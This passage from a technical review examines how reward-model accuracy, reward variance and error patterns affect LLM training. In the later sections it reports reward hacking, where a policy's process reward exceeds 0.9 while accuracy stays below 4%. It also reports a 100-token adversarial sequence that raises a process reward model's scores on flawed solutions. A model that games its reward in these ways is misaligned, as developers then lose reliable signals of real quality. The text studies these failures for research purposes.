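Assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately and that it uses the raw scores, minus their average. Write g for true quality. Average quality then begins to rise at the rate

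$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big(g(y) - \bar g\big)$$

With four equally likely responses, this is a quarter of the covariance between score and quality. The covariance is 0.0065 for model A and 0.0425 for model B, so the policy at first improves about 6.5 times as fast with model B, the less accurate one. Both models give the best response the highest score, so both would eventually lead the policy to it.

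The covariance is the product of the correlation between score and quality, the standard deviation of the scores, and the standard deviation of quality. Model B has a lower correlation than model A (0.57, against almost 1), but its covariance is higher because the standard deviation of its scores is 11 times as large.

GRPO reverses this result because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes that factor from the product and leaves the correlation. With very large groups, model A would improve the policy about 1.7 times as fast as model B. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but their main experiments used RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing also does not help when the small differences in score are mistakes, as with the answers about Schrödinger's cat.

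Razin and colleagues also prove a more extreme version of the example, for policies that can adjust each response separately. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response much higher than the rest and can misorder all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the best response, so a model that ranks it first and reverses the order of the others has an accuracy of 0.2%.

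Even with this favourable reward model, the policy must sometimes produce the excellent response in order to improve. The proof's upper bound on the time to improve is inversely proportional to that response's initial probability, so improvement may still take very long on a prompt with a very low solve rate. The theorem also doesn't establish how often such reward models occur in practice. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models don't inherently make training slow, and that at almost any level of accuracy a reward model can work well or badly.

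A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose one policy sometimes gives excellent response a and almost never gives excellent response b, while another does the reverse. A reward model that gives a high score only to a will improve the first policy quickly and the second hardly at all. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore cannot identify the best one for every policy.

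### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests with rated responses. They made five reward models by varying the mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from the other models represented in UltraFeedback. A sixth used the true reward with the gaps between scores compressed and their order unchanged.

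| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

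The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. One of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward in the first couple of passes through the data, but its advantage was temporary. With an imperfect reward, true quality levelled off sooner and could decline if training continued.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated with reward variance at 0.83. It correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, as the covariance in the example would suggest.

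The negative correlations are largely due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow at training policies. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the experiment cannot show whether variance or accuracy made some of them better. The experiment better supports the conclusion that the choice of test responses matters. The ordinary reward model that scored best on UltraFeedback's responses scored worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without quality improving to match.

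In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, and its rewards had the highest variance for every policy. This high variance led to the largest rise in the training score, but true quality did not improve much because the reward model was inaccurate.

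This danger is greater on hard prompts. On the earlier prompt with a 5% solve rate, the verifier with J = 0.10 has a reward variance of 0.248, while a perfect verifier's is 0.048. A developer who compared only reward variance would therefore favour the near-chance verifier by a factor of five. But the covariance between reward and correctness, which is J times the solve rate times the failure rate, is ten times larger for the perfect verifier. Most of the near-chance verifier's variance on such a prompt is noise, so a developer who selects scorers for high variance without checking their accuracy may select for error.

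### Two studies from 2024

Two studies, one led by Xueru Wen and the other by Yanjun Chen (not the Wen and Chen of the earlier sections), had already questioned benchmark accuracy in October 2024. The systems they used are now old, and the studies are of interest mainly for their designs.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They then let each of the ten serve in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. Writing Q for average true reward, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a substitute achieved:

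$$\frac{Q(\text{policy optimized for the substitute}) - Q(\text{initial policy})}{Q(\text{policy optimized for the true reward}) - Q(\text{initial policy})}$$

They optimized the policy in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses, here 1,280, and keeps the one with the highest score, while its weights stay the same. They also trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. The Spearman rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

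The figure for PPO is uncertain. In a later comparison of KL penalties, Wen and colleagues report 0.48 for the same reward models and the same penalty of zero, and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. The 90 combinations also come from only ten policies per method, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Wen and colleagues also looked for test pairs that would make accuracy more informative. For PPO, the best pairs compared one of the highest-ranked responses with a middling one. For best-of-n, it worked better to compare middling responses with poor ones. They attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that most of its responses rank highly and mistakes among good responses matter more. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

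Unlike Razin and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in taking the test responses from the policy's own model. Doing so raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues varied only the share of flipped labels, which probably affects accuracy on responses from any model, while Razin and colleagues varied which model's responses the reward model was trained on.

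In the other study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a family of language models from before the chatbot era, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied accuracy by saving each reward model at different points in its training, which gave ranges of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness.

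The weakness is in how Chen and colleagues measured success. They graded the trained policies with three more reward models, which had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These graders were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so a policy could have lost marks because of the graders' errors. They also show their main result in surface plots, which do not show whether the peaks at moderate accuracy would recur in repeated runs.

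Chen and colleagues' data give mixed support to the idea that more variable rewards produce better policies. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit. Their experiment cannot isolate the cause, because a reward model saved late in training differs from an earlier version in more than its accuracy.

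### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The most useful evidence about near-chance reward models comes from Malik and colleagues, who used PPO to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy's average was 54.1.

In the table, RewardBench 2 is their own benchmark. It usually requires a reward model to pick one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. J is calculated from accuracy on PPE Correctness.

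| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sound models, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 57.5 to 61.6% | 0.15 to 0.23 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Best sabotaged model | 41.4 | 54.5% | 0.09 | 56.4 |
| Second sabotaged model | 22.1 | 52.1% | 0.04 | 54.2 |
| Worst sabotaged model | 6.1 | 40.0% | −0.20 | 38.0 |
| Two models trained on other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 59.3 to 59.5% | 0.19 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
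| Three models built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 63.7 to 64.6% | 0.27 to 0.29 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The first four rows fit the rule that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. The policy lost 16 points with the reward model at J = −0.20 and ended where it started with the one at J = 0.04. It gained 2.3 points at J = 0.09 and 6.1 points with the least accurate sound model, at J = 0.15. Nearly all of the benefit appeared between 52% and 58% accuracy, and higher accuracy brought no visible improvement.

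These few models are not enough to set a threshold for other settings. Malik and colleagues measured accuracy on answers by other language models, and several of the nine tasks test skills that PPE Correctness does not cover. Still, the results show that a reward model can be worth training on even when it is right on fewer than 58% of hard comparisons.

In the last two rows, accuracy does not predict how well a reward model works for PPO. The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct scored highest on both benchmarks and were the best at picking from 16 responses in best-of-n, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Their base model and the policy both descend from Llama 3.1 8B but had different later training. A second set of runs with a weaker KL penalty gave the same pattern.

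Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to a model from the policy's own lineage. One possible reason, based on the third theorem, is that a mismatched reward model may give nearly the same score to the responses this policy tends to write. Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance in these runs, so other explanations remain possible. One is that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, as they found in a separate test.

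### How much the narrow range explains

Studies that compare only good reward models tend to find weak correlations with accuracy. Part of the reason is statistical. If height and weight are closely related across a whole population, they will be less closely related among people who are all within two centimetres of the same height, because other influences on weight then account for most of the differences. When the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of ρ in the full group becomes

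$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

in a group whose spread is u times as wide. A correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.27 among reward models with a quarter of the spread in accuracy.

In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the trained policy's score is 0.88 across the twelve matched reward models, calculated from the published results. It stays at about 0.88 without the worst sabotaged model, so that model isn't responsible for it. Among the nine sound models alone, the correlation is −0.26. Their RewardBench 2 scores spread about 30% as widely as those of all twelve, and the standard formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of 0.50 for a spread that narrow. A correlation of −0.26 would seldom arise by chance if the true value were 0.50, even with only nine models, so the narrow range probably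 explains much of the change but not all of it.

The rest looks like a real plateau. A straight line fitted to the results without the worst sabotaged model would predict a gain of about 2.5 points from the lowest-scoring of the nine reward models to the highest. Instead, the policy trained with the lowest-scoring one finished slightly ahead, at 60.2 against 59.8. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint from runs with several settings, which would hide any decline after an early peak and make the reward models look more alike than they are.

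Random variation also matters when the differences are this small. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two-thirds of the range across all nine, so ranking the reward models by their PPO results would be unreliable.

Wen and colleagues found the same problem in an extra experiment, where their reward models differed in how much of the data they had learned from rather than in how many labels were wrong. Accuracy then predicted best-of-n results much less well, which they attribute to the reward models' similar accuracies.

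However, a narrow range of accuracies cannot explain the results for the three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct. They had the highest accuracy but produced policies close to the worst, and adding more reward models between them and the others would not change that. A narrow range also cannot explain why Razin and colleagues' compressed reward was slow to train with despite being 100% accurate. These cases show that accuracy can fail as a guide to training. The flat results among similar reward models mostly show that a difference of a few points in accuracy matters little.

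### The case for accuracy

Frick and colleagues tested how well the measures in their PPE benchmark predict what people think of a policy trained with a given reward model, and accuracy predicted it best. They took nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model turned them into training pairs by matching its top-scoring response with one from a randomly chosen rank. They then trained one policy per reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other.

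For six days in September 2024, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, which means the highest-rated policy should beat the lowest-rated one in about 56% of direct comparisons. The model had a rating of 1178 before this training. Four of the nine policies scored lower than that, but by less than the margin of error.

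Reward models that agreed more often with people's choices in an earlier set of votes tended to produce policies that people preferred. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt it handled worst. They suggest that a good average offers little protection because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was less predictive. Based on the published figures, its correlation with the ratings is about 0.6, across reward models whose accuracy ranged only from 56 to 69%. The difference isn't surprising, because the ratings also come from people's votes.

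Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models near the top of that benchmark, so the narrow range of scores weakens this result. Malik and colleagues later suggested that developers might have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, which would also make its top scores less informative.

The findings of Frick and colleagues fit the theory of reward variance better than they first appear to, because their version of DPO uses only the order of the reward model's scores. If the scores moved closer together but kept their order, the reward model would select the same pairs and train the same policy. Best-of-n also uses only the order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and best-of-16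 results across 113 reward models. Reward variance can matter only when the training method uses the sizes of the scores, as RLOO and PPO do. It should matter less in GRPO, which removes the scores' overall scale.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of verifiers in which accuracy seems to have mattered a great deal. Verifiers that were right 81% of the time or less made the policy worse, and those right at least 92% of the time improved it. This conflicts with Malik and colleagues' finding that extra accuracy brought little benefit among sound reward models, and with the idea that any positive J helps.

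But the percentages may not be comparable. The nine sound reward models scored far higher on the original RewardBench than on PPE Correctness, so a threshold such as 81% applies only to the test that produced it. If the test used single answers rather than pairs, the mix of right and wrong answers would matter too. A judge with systematic errors could also be harmful at an accuracy that would be adequate if its errors were random.

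### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Pairwise accuracy gives a reward model full credit for choosing the right response, regardless of the reason for the choice. Two papers from 2026, *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, deal with reward models that choose the right response for the wrong reasons. Such a model can still score well on a benchmark when it is no longer useful for training.

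Suppose a reward model always prefers the answer that shows more working, and the right answer shows more working in 70% of a benchmark's pairs. Its accuracy is 70%. A second reward model checks the reasoning, makes some mistakes, and also scores 70%. A policy trained on the first learns to show long working in every answer, right or wrong. If the amount of working is then unrelated to correctness, the first reward model is right on only half of the pairs drawn from the policy's new answers, while the second may still be right on 70%, provided the new answers are no harder to check.

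The benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, so it would show no change in either model. Reward variance at the start of training would not reveal the difference either, because it could be high for both. The developer could detect the difference by measuring accuracy again on responses sampled partway through training, but this requires correct labels, which are expensive to get on hard prompts.

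## Are reward errors on hard prompts random or systematic?

Longer training can make up for many random errors, but it can reinforce systematic ones. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show which kind a scorer makes on hard prompts, but other measurements partly do.

### What random errors would look like

One test is to score the same response many times, since averaging removes only random errors. If the earlier verifier with J = 0.10 made random errors, averaging 100 scorings of each answer would raise its pairwise accuracy from 55% to about 92%.

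Another test compares a scorer's errors on several responses to the same prompt. If the errors are random, wrongly accepting one answer doesn't make the scorer more or less likely to accept another wrong answer. The last test compares different judges' errors on the same items. If the errors are random, the judges rarely make the same mistake, and a majority vote among several similarly good judges is more accurate than any one of them.

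Studies of the last two kinds summarize their results with a formula from survey sampling. If n scores have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho}$$

independent scores. With ρ = 0, all n count in full. With ρ = 1, they are worth one.

### Scoring the same response again

Rule-based checkers and reward models normally give the same text the same score, so scoring a text again is informative only for AI judges, which sample their verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Nine language models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They labeled the pairs once at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and again at 0.5, which adds some randomness.

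Raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the average correlation between two judges' errors, which went from 0.391 to 0.393. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels changed it just as little. If chance variation caused many of the errors, the higher temperature should have lowered the correlation. The errors therefore seem to come from the items being judged, although a judge that answers in one word may rarely change its answer at that temperature.

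Some verdicts may still be guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that judges gave for their choices with the reasons people gave. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response, its reasons were flawed 26% of the time, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 34%. A judge that recognized the better response in 59% of pairs and guessed on the rest would have numbers like Gemini's. It would be right about 79% of the time, with 26% of its correct choices due to luck. But a judge can also apply a bad reason consistently, such as always preferring the more upbeat message, and only repeated scoring would distinguish that from guessing.

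### Errors across the responses to one prompt

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them with rule-based checkers. Checker errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560). By the formula above, eight scores are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones at that correlation. In a smaller, exploratory sample from a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.657.

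The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with a unit written out, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. When a problem's answer is a fraction, all eight responses tend to give fractions, so a checker that misreads one may misread them all.

However, random errors can also produce a correlation when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. If the policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, all the errors fall on the solved problems, and the correlation across all groups is 0.18. Xin acknowledges that difficulty may explain part of the 0.53 and leaves separating out its effect to future work.

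The paper also doesn't explain how it distinguishes a checker's error from a wrong answer. It calculates the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the answer key, without human labels. If some wrong answers counted as checker errors, the 0.53 correlation would partly reflect which problems the model can solve. Rewards do cluster by problem. In about 65% of groups, all eight answers got the same reward, compared with the 9% expected if every problem were equally hard, but a perfect checker would produce such clusters too.

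Other results give clearer evidence that rule-based checkers make systematic errors. For a separate part of the study, people labelled 5,556 of the answers. A checker that compares numerical values agreed with their labels on 99.2% of small numbers but only 75.0% of answers that ended in a full stop. Gupta and Joshi describe an earlier audit by Xin in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger.

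Errors shared by a whole group may do less harm than the correlation suggests. If a checker rejects all eight answers to a prompt, that prompt produces no update. Xin compared four checkers and found that switching from one to another changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. For these checkers, shared failures probably waste prompts more often than they push the policy in the wrong direction. An AI judge or reward model that accepts some wrong answers and rejects others is more dangerous.

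### Errors across judges

The nine judges in Kohli's study were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes on the sentence pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. The predicted figure for independent judges of the same quality was 94%. On RewardBench, which asks for the better of two responses, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors on the sentence pairs more alike.

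Judges could share errors because some items are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli divided the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, by how much 100 people disagreed about each, and simulated judges whose errors depended only on the level and the correct label. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, or 13.5% with ten levels. Shuffling each judge's errors among items at the same level reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060.

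This is good evidence that more than difficulty for people is involved, but items that people find easy may still be hard for language models. The correct label was also only the majority opinion of the 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the judges did share a bias toward "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

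*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading proprietary judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between one of these judges and an open-weight judge. If the same items were hard for every judge, the second correlation should be higher, although differing error rates limit how high it can be. For example, if one judge errs on 5% of pairs and another on 25%, their errors cannot have a correlation above 0.40.

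Wrong labels in the benchmark could also produce this contrast. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, proprietary judges make random errors on 2% of pairs, and open-weight judges make them on 25%. When a label is wrong, a judge that answers correctly appears to err. The apparent errors of two proprietary judges would have a correlation of 0.48, because many of them come from the same wrong labels. The correlation between a proprietary judge and an open-weight judge would be 0.11.

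That is close to the measured pattern, but the same assumptions give only 0.03 between two open-weight judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that open-weight judges share more errors with each other than with proprietary ones. Wrong labels alone would not explain this difference, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

### Harder problems and stronger models

Errors also vary with the problem and with the model that answers it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer problems and verify one another's answers without an answer key. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

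Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare the response with it. In 39.1% of the false negatives (rejected right answers) on hard problems, the verifier made a mistake in doing so. The share of wrong answers that verifiers caught had no consistent relation to difficulty.

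An error rate that rises with difficulty is systematic because it depends on the prompt, but the policy can't exploit it by changing how it writes. The errors within one prompt could still be random. The equation for random errors would then apply to each prompt separately, with a lower J on harder prompts, and the policy would still improve wherever J was positive.

For problems that the models solved in 10 to 30% of attempts, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics but fell below 0.5 on natural-language reasoning questions from logic tests and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond. J was therefore negative on the reasoning questions, so the verifiers accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. One possible cause is that a verifier that makes a common mistake in its own solution will accept responses with the same mistake and reject correct ones.

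The answering model's strength mainly affected how well verifiers detected wrong answers. The fall from 68% to 17% mentioned earlier occurred when Qwen2.5-72B verified answers by Qwen3-32B instead of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' wrong answers more often contained contradictions or basic calculation errors. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. This supports the idea that verifiers detect visible flaws and accept mistakes that read well.

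Wrong answer keys could exaggerate the fall. If the key is wrong for 2% of problems, about 28% of the answers marked wrong are actually right for a model that solves 95% of problems, compared with 2% for a model that solves half. The study makes this worse by measuring detection only on problems where every model had at least one answer marked wrong, a condition that problems with wrong keys almost always meet. But wrong keys would explain the whole fall only if about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes were correct, which seems too many.

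### Preference for surface form

A more direct way to find systematic errors is to change how a response is written and see whether its score changes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one altered to attract a high score. On average, each model scored the good response higher in 68 to 84% of pairs. When the alteration was removing hedges ("hedge stripping"), one model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%.

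An accuracy of 21% is equivalent to J = −0.57. Random errors can hide a reward model's preference for right answers, but they cannot turn that preference into a strong one for a recognizable kind of bad answer. Results far below chance, such as this one and the 28.4% that a leading reward model scored on RM-Bench's hard mathematics pairs, are therefore some of the best evidence of systematic error.

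AI judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening for a solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 66.8% of these responses, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

A reward model may also look insensitive to style until a policy trains against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final result. Rephrasing ordinary solutions or making them wordier usually changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by replacing the question with an unrelated one, its high scores mostly stayed high.

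Gupta and Joshi trained a small policy on competition problems, using only the process reward. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style, meaning the part that disappeared when the responses were rephrased. Since accuracy was so low, little of the remaining 57% can reflect correct answers. Some of it probably came from reasoning that looked valid however it was worded.

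Tiwari and colleagues also used problems from 2024 to find a sequence of 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. When they added it to flawed solutions to problems from 2025, the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model rose from 0.305 to 0.924, so the error did not depend on a particular problem. A larger model from the same developer was much more resistant to the attack, and the attack failed on Qwen's model.

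People designed the alterations and attacks in these experiments. A policy's natural mistakes may be harder to detect because they aren't deliberate. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 includes both natural mistakes and subtle errors that Malik and colleagues instructed models to make. They kept an answer only if two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate.

That rule is less reliable if judges make the same errors. When both models miss a mistake, the answer is labeled accurate, and when only one misses it, the answer is dropped. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the most convincing mistakes, although Malik and colleagues did check examples by hand. Kohli used the original RewardBench to avoid a related problem, since testing language models against labels from language models would be circular.

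### Separating difficulty from a preference for certain mistakes

Errors may be correlated for at least three reasons. A hard prompt can raise the error rate for every response and every judge. A wrong answer key can make correct verdicts look like shared errors. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Judges may also be biased toward certain mistakes. A correlation pooled over many prompts cannot show how much each cause contributes.

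Researchers could separate random errors from systematic ones by collecting several wrong answers to the same prompt and having a judge score each one repeatedly. Suppose the judge accepts wrong answers 40% of the time overall. The table shows how often it might accept each of five answers.

| Wrong answer | Only the prompt's difficulty matters | The judge prefers certain mistakes |
|---|---|---|
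| First | 40% | 100% |
| Second | 40% | 100% |
| Third | 40% | 0% |
| Fourth | 40% | 0% |
| Fifth | 40% | 0% |

With 20 scorings per answer, chance alone would put most of the figures in the middle column between 20% and 60%, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Training would repeatedly push the policy towards the same two mistakes only in the second case.

To tell whether reward errors are random or systematic, experts would have to check the answer key and mark every response, so that correct answers weren't counted as mistakes. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so researchers could reword each wrong answer several times while keeping its mistake. If the score stayed wrong in every wording, the reward model would be misjudging the content, but if the score changed with the wording, the model would be responding to style. Comparing judges from unrelated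 model families would show whether they all accept the same mistakes.

None of these researchers ran this experiment on expert-level prompts. Xin used school and competition mathematics, and Kohli used everyday sentences and general preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues came closest by including GPQA Diamond, but each verifier gave only one verdict on each response. They also grouped responses by problem or by answering model and did not compare individual wrong answers to the same problem.

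A developer can do part of the experiment without expert labels by having an AI judge score each of the policy's answers to hard prompts 20 times. If the verdict on each answer hardly changes, most of the judge's errors are systematic, and averaging more of its scores won't remove them.

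## Does more optimization help or harm when the reward is weak?

Whether developers should optimize more or less against a weak reward depends on the kind of systematic errors the scorer makes. If the errors are unrelated to quality, choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality a little. But if the policy can produce many of the responses that the scorer overrates, choosing by score can lower quality. Developers can optimize harder by keeping the best of a larger sample, training for longer or weakening the KL penalty.

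### Normal errors unrelated to quality

Wen and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The correlation between score and quality is

$$c = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

They calculate pairwise accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact formula. Take two responses to the same prompt. Let U be the difference in quality and S the difference in score, each divided by its standard deviation. Then S = cU + √(1 − c²)W, where W is a standard normal variable independent of U. Now plot U and W as the coordinates of a point, so that every direction from the origin is equally likely. The sign of U changes across one line through the origin and the sign of S across another, and the lines cross at an angle of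 arccos(c). The scorer misorders the pair when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges where the signs differ. These wedges cover arccos(c)/π of all directions, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

At 55% accuracy, c is about 0.156.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when a developer selects for the score, a response that scores s points above average has an expected quality c²s above average. At 55% accuracy, c² is 0.024, so expected quality rises only about 2.4% as much as the score.

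The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-n sampling that keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses therefore raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations. It raises average quality by 1.77c standard deviations, where c is the correlation between score and quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation c | True gain as a share of score gain | Quality gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
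|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.156 | 2.4% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.309 | 9.5% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.707 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.951 | 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1.77 |

The policy moves equally far from its starting point in every row. The usual measure of this distance is the *KL divergence*, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

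Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the optimized one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n no matter how good the scorer is, which gives 1.84 for n = 16.

Choosing from more responses helps even when the scorer is weak, but the improvement is slow. With a scorer that is 55% accurate, the response ranked highest out of 1,000 is 0.51 standard deviations better than average. With a perfect scorer, choosing between two responses gives a larger gain of 0.56 standard deviations.

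Correctness is all or nothing, so the normal model fits it only loosely, but the conclusion is similar. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time. Scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with slightly different averages, so that the scorer ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 55% of pairs. Best-of-16 then picks a right answer about 6.7% of the time. With a perfect scorer, it would pick a right answer whenever the 16 samples included one, which would happen 56% of the time.

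Training behaves the same way under these assumptions. For a divergence of D, the best policy raises the average score by √(2D) standard deviations and average quality by c√(2D). Quality therefore keeps rising in proportion to the square root of the divergence, but more slowly when the scorer is weak. This is the graded-score version of the claim that random errors only slow learning.

### Measured overoptimization

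Gao and colleagues measured what happens to this line with real reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

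The gold score rose and then fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. This is *overoptimization*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. When β = 0, both formulas give the straight line of the normal model. When β is above zero, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could optimize against them for longer before quality fell.

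Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

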